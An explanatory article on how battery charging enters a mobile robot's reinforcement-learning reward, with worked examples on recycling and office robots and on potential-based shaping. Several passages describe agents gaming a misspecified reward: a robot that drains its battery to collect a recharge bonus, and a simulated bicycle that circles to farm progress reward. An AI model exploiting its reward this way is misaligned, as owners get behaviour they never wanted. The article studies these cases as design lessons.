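# Robots that keep themselves charged: how energy maintenance is written into a robot's reward, and what it costs the task

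## Why a self-charging robot poses a reward design problem

A self-charging robot is a mobile robot that runs on a battery and returns to a charger without human help. Many robot vacuum cleaners and warehouse transport vehicles do this. Such a robot usually cannot charge and do its assigned task at the same time. Some robots get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. The designer has to specify what raises the score. Clean floors and delivered parcels clearly should, but it is much less clear whether a full battery should too.

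*Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) simulates a small office robot with one battery, one work site and one charger, roughly modelled on a real machine at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Its battery holds about 2.8 ampere-hours. The robot charges at 2 amperes, draws 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, and needs about 85 seconds to get from the charger to the work site. A full charge takes 84 minutes and provides enough energy for the round trip and about 40 minutes of work, so a robot that always charges fully spends roughly two thirds of its time at the charger. It earns no reward while charging or driving. If the battery runs out away from the charger, the robot stops permanently and earns no further reward.

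A factory arm runs off the mains, and a solar-powered robot can gather energy while it works, so both avoid the problem. For other robots, according to Wawerla and Vaughan, the common solution in 2008 was to stop work and charge when the state of charge (the energy left, as a share of the battery's capacity) fell below a fixed threshold. This rule is easy to build, but it gives no basis for choosing 20 per cent over 10. In an earlier surveying experiment by the pair, an adaptive threshold gave a higher work rate than a fixed one, and a method that maximised the rate directly beat both by a large margin. Comparing the methods required a measure of how well the robot had done, and a reward is one such measure.

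### Reward, policy and the value of charge

In reinforcement learning, the state is whatever the controller takes into account when it selects an action. For the office robot, this is its location and state of charge. Its actions are to work, to charge and to drive between the two sites. After each action, the robot receives a number called a reward. The simulation uses a pure task reward of one unit for every second of work and zero for everything else. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a charging threshold is one part of a policy.

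The last term is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If β is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the robot's total score is

r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + β³r₃ + …

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. Wawerla and Vaughan set β to 0.9997 per second in their simulation. That looks like almost no discounting, but it compounds: a second of work done an hour from now counts for about a third of a second of work done at once. Every minute at the charger therefore costs something, because it pushes all later work further into the future.

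This reward has no term for the battery, but a full battery at the work site is still much better than an empty one, because the robot can go on to earn a lot of reward by working. Charge here has instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having only as a means to something else. If the designer adds a point for every minute on the charger, charge also has intrinsic value, because the robot collects reward for it whatever it leads to. An observer watching the robot plug itself in could not tell the two cases apart, but they differ when the work runs out. The instrumental value of charge then falls to zero, while the robot can still earn a point for every minute on the charger.

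A robot's owner has no use for charge in itself. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, the goal for both robot and owner is to get the most reward from the task, no matter how long the robot lasts, which they regard as a key difference between robots and animals. On that view, the task reward already covers everything the owner wants, and any extra term, such as a reward for charge, can only distort it.

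A robot that learns the value of charge by trial and error has to visit states where the battery is nearly empty, and a mistake there ends its learning. For this reason, Wawerla (2010) argues in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* that trial-and-error methods do not suit a single robot learning within its own lifetime. The objection is weaker for policies that engineers train in simulation first, because a simulated robot can run flat thousands of times. Delayed reward also makes learning harder. After the office robot plugs in for a full charge, its first reward comes some 5,000 seconds later, and a learning program has to trace that reward back over all those steps. A bonus for charging, or a penalty for a flat battery, gives a much earlier signal, but the designer is then rewarding something the owner never asked for. How much this harms the task depends on the size of the extra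 term and when it applies.

### Tortoises, fungi and the work–refuel cycle

One of the earliest attempts at a self-charging robot had no reward. By December 1949, W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, was showing the press two electromechanical "tortoises" called Elmer and Elsie. Each had a photoelectric cell that turned with the front wheel, and two amplifying valves (vacuum tubes), each working a relay. In the dark, the steering motor swept the cell round while the machine crept forward. A moderate light, amplified by both valves, switched the second relay, which stopped the steering and sent the tortoise towards the light at full speed. A bright light also switched the first relay. The steering then restarted at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) calls this the "dazzle state".

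The charging scheme relied on a quirk of this circuit, which Holland reconstructed from Walter's papers in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003). As the batteries ran down, the amplifiers lost gain, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer triggered the swerve. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would turn away from the hutch, while one with a low battery would drive straight in. The charger would hold it still until the battery was full and the gain had recovered, and then the lamp would drive it out again. The circuit that steered the tortoise into the hutch did not measure the battery's charge or compare it with a set level. Only the recharging system did anything similar, with a relay that reconnected the motors once the battery reached a set voltage.

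The design may never have worked. Holland found no record of the whole cycle running with complete success, and Walter conceded that most of his machines, left alone, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp set the first hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never got a charger. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a web page on the circuits, adds that neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have shown the low-battery effect, though some fine adjustment might produce it. The page also reprints a rival explanation that K. H. Fletcher published in 1951, in which the weak battery cannot turn the steering motor, so the tortoise fails to swerve. The photographs show Elsie entering the lit hutch, which is evidence only that the tortoise could steer towards a lamp.

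The tortoises also had no job for charging to interrupt. Masanao Toda, a Japanese psychologist, imagined a robot that did have one. The first version of his thought experiment appeared in Hokkaido University's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* in August 1961. His Fungus Eater is a robot that collects uranium ore on a distant planet. Everything it does uses energy, including computation, and its only fuel is a fungus that grows wild there. If the fungus runs out, the robot dies. Toda wanted psychologists to study whole agents in a world like this instead of isolated faculties in a laboratory. According to Wawerla, Toda gave ore an "absolute" (intrinsic) utility in proportion to its amount. Fungus had only an "induced" (instrumental) utility, because it lets the robot keep collecting ore.

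Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, turned the story into a game with a solution. In Wawerla's account of the rules, the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, and each round burns one unit of fuel. The player chooses to focus on fungus or uranium, and what turns up is then random. If both turn up, the player gets the one chosen; otherwise, the player gets whatever is there. The game ends early if the fuel runs out, and only uranium counts toward the score. In one example, the chance of uranium in any round is 0.5, and one fungus provides three units of fuel.

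Suppose the player is burning the last unit of fuel when a fungus and uranium both turn up. Taking the uranium earns 1 and ends the game. Taking the fungus earns nothing now but fuels up to three more rounds, each with an expected 0.5 of uranium. If only one round is left after this one, the fungus is worth 0.5, so the player should take the uranium and starve. If two are left, the options tie. If three are left, the fungus is worth 1.5, so the player should eat. Under the same objective, whether the player should survive depends here only on how many rounds are left.

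Wawerla criticizes two features of Toda's original robot. First, it can store unlimited fungus, so it could gather all its fungus and then mine until the end, choosing between gathering and mining only once in its lifetime. A battery of limited capacity forces a robot to make that choice repeatedly. Second, Toda did not penalize delay, so a kilogram of ore mined today was worth the same as a kilogram mined tomorrow after a day of rest. Wawerla fixes this with a discount factor.

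David McFarland, an animal behaviour researcher who carried ideas from that field into robotics, studied this repeated decision. He and Emmet Spier studied "basic cycles", which Wawerla and Vaughan call work–refuel cycles. A cycle is one round of working, travelling to the energy source, refuelling and travelling back. McFarland and Spier also proposed a simple rule for choosing between these activities, based on how much the robot lacks and what it can sense nearby. Wawerla's thesis adopts much of McFarland's framework. It describes a robot by a few state variables, such as stored energy, some of which have a lethal limit. It defines a robot as self-sufficient if it meets all its essential needs at every moment, over a long period, in a given environment.

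Self-sufficiency is different from autonomy, which for McFarland depended on how far an outsider can control the agent. The solar-powered Mars Exploration Rovers supplied their own energy but moved only on instructions from Pasadena. However, a robot that relies on a person for fuel is to that extent under that person's control. Wawerla cites McFarland's work with Tom Bösser for the point that people invest in a robot only for its assigned task, so a self-sufficient robot that kept itself perfectly charged and did nothing else would be worthless to its owner.

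Spier and McFarland thought that problems with a single resource were too simple to reveal much about decision-making, and preferred problems with two. Wawerla disagrees, arguing that the difficulty comes from the number of mutually exclusive actions and that two are enough. The office robot supports his argument, because it has only one resource but must still divide its time between working and charging.

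### Five ways to put energy into the objective

A designer can include energy in a robot's objective in at least five ways, and a single robot can combine several of them. This division is a provisional one for comparing robots and does not come from the literature.

- Task reward only: the designer pays for the assigned task and nothing else, so charge has purely instrumental value.
- Depletion penalty: the designer adds a negative reward that the robot receives when its battery runs flat.
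- Charging bonus: the designer pays the robot for charging or for capturing a battery, as in the Cyber Rodents, small robots that foraged for battery packs.
- Drive: the controller computes a number that grows with the gap between the present state of charge and a preferred level, and the robot gains by shrinking it.
- Energy constraint: the designer sets a limit on the state of charge that the controller may not cross, however much task reward lies beyond it.

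In the Fungus Eater's game, a penalty for running out of fuel and a bonus for each fungus can produce different behavior. When the player is on its last unit of fuel with one round still to come, task reward alone leads it to take the uranium and starve. A depletion penalty worth more than half a unit of uranium makes it eat instead. If the player has plenty of fuel in the final round, it cannot run out, so the penalty has no effect and the player takes the uranium, as the owner would wish. A bonus for each fungus still applies in that round, and if it is worth more than a unit of uranium, the player gathers fuel that it can never use.

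## The can-collecting robot: what penalties and bonuses do to the best policy

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's recycling robot, which collects empty soda cans in an office, is a teaching example in reinforcement learning that is small enough to solve by hand. According to *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Farsang and Szegletes, 2021), the idea came from a real mobile robot that Connell built. The controller's only input is whether the battery is high or low. This model of a battery is very crude, but it lets a designer find exactly where a penalty or bonus changes the best policy.

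### Two states and three actions

At each step the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, if its battery is low, return to its base to recharge. Searching uses energy, but waiting does not. If the robot starts a search with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and otherwise drops to low. If it starts with a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and otherwise runs out, and staff have to carry the robot to its charger.

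| Battery | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | search reward |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | search reward |
| high | wait | high | 1 | wait reward |
| low | search | low | β | search reward |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | wait reward |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The search and wait rewards are the average number of cans the robot collects with each action. The objective therefore combines a task reward with a penalty for depleting the battery, and it gives no reward for charging.

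Wawerla and Vaughan's office robot stopped permanently when its battery ran out. When the can-collecting robot's battery runs out, someone takes it to be recharged, and it is back at work on the next step with a high battery. A rescue therefore has the same result as a recharge, apart from the reward of −3.

### How large the penalty has to be

This example uses hypothetical numbers to keep the arithmetic short. α is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Searching brings in 2 cans per step and waiting brings in 1. The discount factor is 0.9, written γ from here on because β is now a probability.

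Take the policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. Write V(high) and V(low) for the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from each state. Then

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Putting the second line into the first gives V(high) = 2 + 0.882 V(high). So V(high) is 2 ÷ 0.118, or about 16.95, and V(low) is about 15.25.

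We can check whether any policy does better by changing one action at a time and returning to the original policy afterwards. On a low battery, waiting for a step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15.25, or 14.73, and searching is worth 0.6 × (2 + 0.9 × 15.25) + 0.4 × (−3 + 0.9 × 16.95), or 14.34. Both are less than the original policy's 15.25. On a high battery, waiting for a step is worth 16.25, which is less than the original policy's 16.95. If no single change helps, no combination of changes does either, so the original policy is the best one.

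Suppose the rescue penalty falls from 3 to P. Compared with recharging at once, searching on a low battery has a 0.6 chance of bringing in 2 cans, which is worth 1.2 on average. In that case it also delays the recharge by a step, which loses a tenth of 15.25. The average loss from the delay is 0.6 × 1.525, or 0.92, leaving a gain of about 0.28. The robot also has a 0.4 chance of incurring the penalty, and the average penalty of 0.4P cancels the gain when P is about 0.71.

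If the penalty for a rescue is below 0.71, the best policy is to search until the battery is flat and be carried back, rather than drive home to recharge. With no penalty, that policy is worth 17.75 starting from a high battery and 16.50 from a low one.

The same steps give the break-even penalty for other values, as long as waiting is not the best action in either state:

break-even penalty = β ÷ (1 − β) × [search reward − (1 − γ) × V(low)]

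Here V(low) is still the value under the policy of recharging when low, and β ÷ (1 − β) is the average number of successful searches before the robot runs flat. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 increases that average from 1.5 to 9 and raises the break-even penalty to about 4.3, so a penalty of 3 no longer keeps the robot from running flat. The penalty must be heavier when the battery is more likely to survive another search, because the robot can collect more cans between rescues.

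Whether a robot that deliberately runs flat is misbehaving depends on how much trouble a rescue causes. If someone who is passing anyway can put the robot on its charger in a moment, a penalty of half a can may be about right, and the owner should be happy to have the extra cans. If each rescue takes a technician away from other work, that penalty is too low. The robot maximises its reward correctly in both cases. A depletion penalty that matches the actual trouble of a rescue is part of what the owner wants, so it does not distort the task as an arbitrary extra term would.

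### Where the best policy switches

Farsang and Szegletes varied this environment's rewards and probabilities and calculated the best policy each time, without training an agent. They solved the Bellman optimality equations, which set the value of each action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The solution is exact, so an odd policy can't be the result of a learning algorithm that failed to converge. This method is practical here because there are only five state–action pairs, far fewer than for a warehouse fleet that learns when to charge.

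One of their experiments varied the rescue reward from −2.5 to 0, with a search reward of 1, a wait reward of 0, α = 0.3, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. When the battery was high, searching was always best. When it was low, recharging was best until the rescue reward reached about −0.67, and searching was best from there up to 0. The formula above gives the same threshold. The two researchers remark that the switching point can come as a surprise without this kind of analysis.

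They also varied the wait reward from −2 to 2, with β at 0.1 and a rescue reward of −3. Below about 0.55, the robot should search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. Between 0.55 and 1, it should search when the battery is high and wait for cans when it is low, so it never recharges. Above 1, it should wait in both states. Raising the wait reward from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore make the robot search only until its battery first ran low, then wait permanently.

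With a search reward of 1, a wait reward of 0 and a rescue reward of −3, varying the probabilities α and β never made searching a bad choice on a high battery. On a low battery, recharging was best over most of the range, but searching became best once β was high enough. With α at 0.3, the formula puts that switch at a β of about 0.87.

*Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (Corlay and Sibel, 2023) gives an example in which the penalty is too small to make the robot avoid rescues. The reward is −1 for a rescue, 0.9 for searching and 0.4 for waiting. The discount factor is 0.8, and a search leaves the battery state unchanged with probability 0.8. The policy with the highest expected reward is to search in both states. The robot would recharge if the penalty were above about 1.12, which is only slightly larger than the one used.

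Corlay and Sibel addressed a different weakness, that an expected total doesn't measure the risk of a bad outcome. From a low battery, always searching has an expected value of 3.18, but an unlucky robot may end up with less than the 2 it would be certain to get by waiting for ever. They changed the objective to the probability that the total exceeds a chosen level. On a low battery, waiting is then better than searching if the level is a little under 2, but worse if it is a little over. A bigger penalty would also discourage rescues, but a robot that maximises expected reward would still risk needing one whenever the expected cans were worth more than the expected penalty.

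### A bonus that drains the battery

Farsang and Szegletes kept the reward for recharging at zero in all their experiments, so their results do not show what a charging bonus does. Extending the worked example can show its effect.

In the first office, where searching brings in 2 cans and waiting 1, the robot's best policy is already to recharge whenever its battery is low, and no positive bonus changes that. A bonus can also replace the penalty for being rescued. Without that penalty, a bonus of about 0.53 per recharge is enough to make the robot drive itself to the charger. A designer who tested the bonus only in this office would conclude that it was safe.

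Now suppose the robot moves to an office where people gladly hand it their cans but it finds few by itself. Waiting brings in 2 cans per step and searching only 1, whereas the original example assumes that searching brings in more. The robot should now wait for ever, whatever its battery state, which is worth 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting uses no energy, so the charger no longer has any instrumental value.

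Add a bonus of b for each recharge. For a robot that searches when high and recharges when low, the equations become

V(high) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)]

V(low) = b + 0.9 × V(high)

which give V(high) = (1 + 0.18b) ÷ 0.118. This passes 20 when b is about 7.56. Above that, the best policy on a high battery is to go out searching, because searching is the only way to run the battery down, and a low battery is the only state in which the robot can collect the bonus.

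With a bonus of 10, the robot's score when it starts with a high battery rises from 20 to about 23.7. On the same scale, the cans it collects are worth only 8.5, compared with 20 if it had waited. In the long run, it collects five cans every six steps, although it could have collected twelve by waiting.

The threshold is that high because draining the battery takes time. A high battery lasts five searches on average, and each search brings in one can fewer than waiting would. The robot then misses two more cans that it could have collected by waiting instead of recharging. Without discounting, the bonus would have to make up for these seven cans, and discounting raises the threshold to 7.56 because the bonus comes at the end of the cycle. If every search drained the battery to low, a bonus of about 3.1 would be enough. With a smaller bonus, between 2 and 7.56, a robot that starts on a low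 battery recharges once, collects the bonus and then waits for ever.

A depletion penalty has no such effect, because a robot that stands still never runs out of charge. The penalty also had no such effect on a well-fuelled Fungus Eater in the final round.

Bonuses for progress have caused the same problem in tasks without batteries. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on part of every lap. The draining robot repeats a similar cycle, in which searching earns too little reward and the recharge that follows earns too much.

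### Potential-based shaping

Both failures share a flaw. The designer pays for a change in one direction and charges nothing when the agent undoes it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids it. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and on each move from s to the next state s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

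to the ordinary reward. This is potential-based shaping. For the recycling robot, Φ can be a function of charge alone. Let Φ(high) be 10 and Φ(low) be 0. A recharge then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9, which as a plain bonus would be more than enough to set off the draining. But the search that takes the battery from high to low now costs 10, and each step that the robot spends on a high battery costs 1.

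Over two steps that begin and end on a high battery, a robot that drains its battery and then recharges gets shaping terms of −10 and then +9, which with discounting come to −10 + 8.1 = −1.9. A robot that waits gets −1 twice, which comes to −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Because the totals are equal, the rewards for collecting cans determine the best policy, which is to wait.

The match holds in general. In the discounted sum of shaping terms along any path, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀ times the last potential, minus the first potential. The γᵀ term fades as T grows, so in the long run every policy that starts from the same state gets the same constant, −Φ(start). Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps within a loop can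 still carry a positive shaping reward, as the recharge does here. But the robot cannot raise its long-run total shaping reward by repeating the loop.

Klassen's slides give the proof from the 1999 paper, which works through the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ × best Q(s′, a′)]

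where R is the ordinary reward. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, attaching the subtracted part to the best Q. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × best (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same. In the second office, with a high battery, waiting is worth 20 and searching once before going back to waiting is worth 19. After shaping, they are worth 10 and 9.

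The same subtraction holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that was nearly the best before shaping is still nearly the best after it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward. A plain bonus can still be safe, as it was in the first office, but it was safe there only because searching happened to yield more reward than waiting.

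### What shaping cannot do

Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't fix a reward whose best policy is bad. If the rescue penalty in the first office is 0.5, the best policy is to let the battery run flat, and no potential changes that. A potential that depends only on charge gives the same bonus, 9, for a rescue as for a recharge, because both take the battery from low to high. A designer who wants the robot to drive itself home has to raise the penalty or reward recharging directly, and is then responsible for the new best policy. Similarly, an owner who wants a full battery at the end of each shift, perhaps as a reserve for emergencies, has to put that into the task reward.

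Shaping can change the course of learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof covers learners that keep their estimates in a table, and that the two behave alike only if adding the same constant to every action's value doesn't affect how they choose actions. Within those limits, the potential is an initial estimate of each state's value.

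The ideal potential Φ is the true value of each state. In the first office, with the penalty back at 3, that means setting Φ(high) to 16.95 and Φ(low) to 15.25. On a low battery, the expected reward on the next step is then 0 for recharging, −0.53 for waiting and −0.92 for searching, so a learner that looked only one step ahead would recharge. This would remove the long delay between plugging in and earning anything, but the designer would need to have solved the problem already to know these values. In practice the potential has to be an estimate. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 in a grid world where a move went the intended way 80 per cent of the time. A rough equivalent for a battery would be the stored energy multiplied by the average task reward per unit of energy.

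Shaping may not help if the potential is a poor estimate. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained simulated agents that saw only nearby squares to cross a small grid to a goal. In one of the two tasks, a line of lava with a single gap lay across the grid, and stepping into the lava ended the run. A potential based on the shortest walkable path helped agents learn this task faster than they did without shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, brought no detectable improvement. In the other task, a wall replaced the lava, and some agents with the path-based potential and a narrower view got stuck in loops and never learned. They also tried a plain bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

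The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This is partly because of how shaping treats the end of a run, which matters for batteries too. If a run can end, a designer normally has to set the potential of every final state to zero to keep the guarantee. The recycling robot has no final state, because staff always revive it, but the office robot that stops for good does. Suppose the office robot's designer writes the potential as a shortfall, with 0 for a full battery and −10 for a nearly empty one. That is a natural choice for anyone used to drive-reduction rewards, which a robot earns by reducing an energy deficit.

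With γ at 0.9, a step on which the battery stays nearly empty then earns a shaping reward of 1, and the step on which it runs flat earns 10. Over a whole lifetime the discounted shaping rewards still add up to the same total, so running flat gains nothing from the shaping. But a learner that has not yet discovered how much work it loses by running flat sees an immediate reward for it. Setting the potential to zero for a flat battery and raising it with charge avoids this, because running flat then earns a shaping reward of zero or less.

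## The work-and-refuel robot: when a task reward alone says recharge, and when it says run flat

The office robot's reward contains neither a charging bonus nor a depletion penalty, and nobody revives the robot if it runs flat. Wawerla and Vaughan show that the task reward alone can still determine how long the robot should charge and how low its battery should get before it stops working, which designers had mostly decided by habit. The robot should keep recharging forever if the work keeps its value for long enough, but should charge once and work until the battery is flat if the work loses its value very quickly.

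In the model, a second of work done t seconds from the start earns β^t, where β is once more the discount factor per second. All the energy rates are constant and known. A second on the charger provides energy for half a second of work or a whole second of driving. The robot starts at the charger with an empty battery. If it charges for c seconds, it can work for

w = 0.5c − 85

seconds, because the 170-second round trip takes as much energy as 85 seconds of work.

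### When to stop working

The robot should stop working either when its battery holds just enough energy for the drive back to the charger or when the battery is empty. If it leaves the work site with more than it needs, the leftover energy won't go into work until after the trip and the next recharge, when work is worth less. If it leaves with some charge but not enough, it will stall on the way and earn nothing for the energy it spent driving.

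The office robot needs about 1.7 per cent of its battery to get home, enough for 85 seconds of driving at 2 amperes. With a threshold of 20 per cent, it would arrive each time with enough charge for nearly eight more minutes of work.

If the robot runs its battery flat, it can spend the energy for the drive home on another 42.5 seconds of work. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that this could be rational on a rescue mission, where the work is very urgent, or where the trip to refuel is very expensive. They give the example of NASA's Viking lander, which carried a nuclear power source to Mars rather than returning to Earth for new batteries.

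### How long to charge

Suppose first that the robot has a single job, so it charges, drives out, works and returns once. Each extra second of charging delays the whole work session by a second and adds half a second of work at the end. When the robot has charged only briefly, the session is short, so the delay loses little reward and the extra work is worth having. As the session gets longer, the delay loses more reward and the work added at the end is worth less.

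The two effects can be compared exactly. Measured from the start of the session, w seconds of work are worth (1 − β^w) ÷ (−ln β). A delay of one second costs a fraction −ln β of that, which is 1 − β^w. The extra work is worth k₁β^w, where k₁ is the charging rate divided by the working rate, here 0.5. The gain and the loss are equal when

β^w = 1 ÷ (1 + k₁)

With k₁ at 0.5, the robot should charge until its last second of work would be worth two thirds of its first. At a β of 0.9997 that gives a session of

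w = ln(2/3) ÷ ln(0.9997) = 1,351.4 seconds

and the charging time follows from the energy balance:

c = (1,351.4 + 85) ÷ 0.5 = 2,872.7 seconds

When Wawerla and Vaughan tried different charging times in a robot simulator, the best was 2,880 seconds (48 minutes), which fills the battery to 57 per cent. A full charge would allow a much longer work session, but the reward for the job would be about 19 per cent lower.

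With repeated work, every extra second on the charger also delays all the later sessions, so the robot should charge for less time. If R₀ is the reward from the first session and T is the length of a whole work–refuel cycle, each session is worth β^T times the one before, and the total is

R₀ ÷ (1 − β^T)

A computer can find the charging time that maximises this by trying every option, since no simple formula gives it. The search is short because the robot's fuel gauge has fewer than 3,000 levels. For β = 0.9997, the best charging time in the model is 1,219 seconds, or about 20 minutes. In the simulation, where each trial lasted 50,000 seconds (nearly 14 hours), it was 1,170 seconds.

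Wawerla and Vaughan attribute the difference to travel times, which varied by up to 6 seconds in the simulator and so shifted the start of work. The robot also had to keep a little spare energy. The difference hardly matters, because in the model, charging for 1,170 seconds instead of 1,219 lowers the total reward by less than 0.1%.

A robot that follows this policy never fills more than a quarter of its battery. It earns about 751 units of discounted reward, against 413 for a robot that always charges fully. But because it spends more time driving, it works 27 per cent of the time, while the robot that charges fully works 32 per cent. Charging fully would therefore be better for an owner who wanted the most hours of work in a year.

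Whether partial charging is best therefore depends on how fast the work loses value. At a β of 0.9997, the work loses half its value in about 39 minutes. By the same equations, a full charge is best for this robot once the work takes about 11 hours or more to lose half its value. In his thesis, Wawerla also has a transport robot refuel completely when its reward is not discounted.

Wawerla and Vaughan believed that they were the first in the robotics literature to say explicitly that a partial charge could be better than a full one. Chen, Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Maximizing Energy Battery Efficiency in Swarm Robotics*, still found that robots generally charged to the maximum every time, without estimating how much energy the next task would need. Charging fully may do no harm in slow, steady work, at least by the standard of the 2008 model, but it's a poor choice for a robot with an urgent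 job and a slow charger.

### One working life or endless cycles

The robot decides whether to return or run flat by comparing two total rewards. If it always returns, it gets the reward from its first session and all later ones. If it runs flat, it gets the reward from the first session and the extra 42.5 seconds of work, but nothing after that.

At a β of 0.9997, the extra work is worth about 7 per cent of the first session, while the later sessions together are worth about 1.3 times as much as the first. The robot should go back to the charger because running flat would lose it all future work, even though its reward includes no bonus for charging and no penalty for a flat battery.

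Wawerla and Vaughan then varied β from 0.985 to 0.9999, choosing the best charging time at each value, and simulated both policies. In the model, running flat is the better policy when β is below 0.9979, and the simulation results closely matched the model. At that discount factor, delaying work by about 330 seconds halves its value.

The returning robot charges for about eight minutes and works for about two and a half. Its next session starts 13 minutes after the last one did, and near the switch, work done that much later is worth only a fifth as much. All the later sessions together are worth a little under a quarter of the first. The extra 42.5 seconds of work the robot gets by running flat are also worth a little under a quarter of the first session, because it can do them immediately.

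With exponential discounting, recharging is worth as much after the hundredth cycle as after the first, so a robot that should recharge once should recharge every time. The Fungus Eater's game is different because the number of rounds is fixed, and starving becomes a better option as the end approaches.

Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that an owner can fine-tune the robot's behaviour by adjusting the discount factor, β, which is convenient because the battery, the distances and the energy rates are usually fixed. But their own result implies that an owner who lowers β to make the robot start work sooner risks stopping it from returning to recharge. As β falls, the best charging time drops from 84 minutes (a full charge) to 20 and then to eight. Lowering β slightly further barely changes the charging time, but the robot no longer comes back.

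### Fixed, adaptive and rate-maximising thresholds

A threshold of 1.7 per cent suits a robot whose only work site is 85 seconds from its charger. A robot that visits many sites needs a different reserve at each one, which a fixed threshold cannot provide.

In *Staying Alive*, Silverman, Nies and colleagues (2002) built a docking station for a Pioneer 2DX, a wheeled research robot. Rechargeable batteries often lasted only a few hours in heavy use, and a person then had to take the robot out of service and connect it to a charger. They programmed the robot to monitor its battery voltage, and according to Wawerla, it went to dock whenever the voltage fell below a fixed level. This let the robot charge without human help, as the project intended, but the threshold was the same whether the robot was beside the dock or at the far end of the building.

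Wawerla and Vaughan's surveying experiment, a 2007 simulation that Wawerla describes in his thesis, shows how much time such a rule can waste. They imagined a robot boat that measured plankton in lakes and had to visit a series of sites in a given order as quickly as possible. Before each leg, it chose whether to go straight to the next site or stop at a charging station first, where it always charged fully. It could also recharge anywhere from solar cells, but only slowly and while stopped, so a bad decision delayed the robot but never stranded it.

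The fixed threshold was the energy needed to reach the charger from the most distant site. This cautious choice sends a robot to charge even when its whole remaining route is near the charger. The adaptive threshold was the energy needed to reach the next site and then the charger. It changed with every leg, so the robot could run its battery much lower when working near the charger.

The rate-maximising rule came from a theory of how animals forage, in which an animal chooses food to get the most energy per unit of time. For each leg it could reach on its remaining charge, the robot calculated the net energy it would gain by visiting the charger on that leg and divided it by the time the visit would take, including the detour. It went to the charger immediately only if the current leg offered the best rate. Waiting could give a better rate if a later leg passed closer to the charger or if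 the battery would be emptier by then. The robot might also top up a half-full battery because the charger was almost on its way, which it would not do under either threshold.

In one example with five sites, the robot using the fixed threshold went to the charger between every pair of sites, and the trip took 6,955 seconds. The trip took 5,742 seconds with the adaptive threshold and 4,544 with the rate-maximising rule. An exhaustive search found a plan that took 4,446 seconds.

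The main experiment ran 83,300 trials, testing many combinations of battery size, solar current and driving current on each of 50 random layouts of 20 sites. A second version added random errors of up to 70 per cent to the robot's estimates of the energy needed for driving. The last two columns give the average extra time compared with the best possible plan.

| Rule | Sites the robot must know | Extra time | Extra time with wrong estimates |
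|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | all of them | 47.5% | 70.6% |
| Adaptive threshold | the next one | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Rate-maximising | those within reach on one charge | 0.6% | 1.6% |

An exhaustive search is impossible for long routes because the number of plans doubles with each added site. On routes of 1,000 sites, the adaptive threshold took about 15 per cent longer than the rate-maximising rule, and the fixed threshold took about 56 per cent longer. The fixed threshold did worst when the sites formed a circle around the charger, taking about 170 per cent longer than the best plan.

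These results are good evidence against one cautious fixed threshold, but they don't show that every fixed threshold is this bad, since a designer who knew the route could have picked a lower one. Most of the improvement comes from simply taking the robot's location into account. The rate-maximising rule does better still, but it needs information about several sites ahead.

Wawerla and Vaughan pointed out the rule's limits a year later. Getting energy as fast as possible lets a robot do as much work as possible, but the rule doesn't account for when the work is done. It also assumes that recharging is always worthwhile and, like both thresholds in the study, fills the battery at every visit. The 2008 model dropped those assumptions, but its world was much simpler, with one work site.

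### What losing the robot costs

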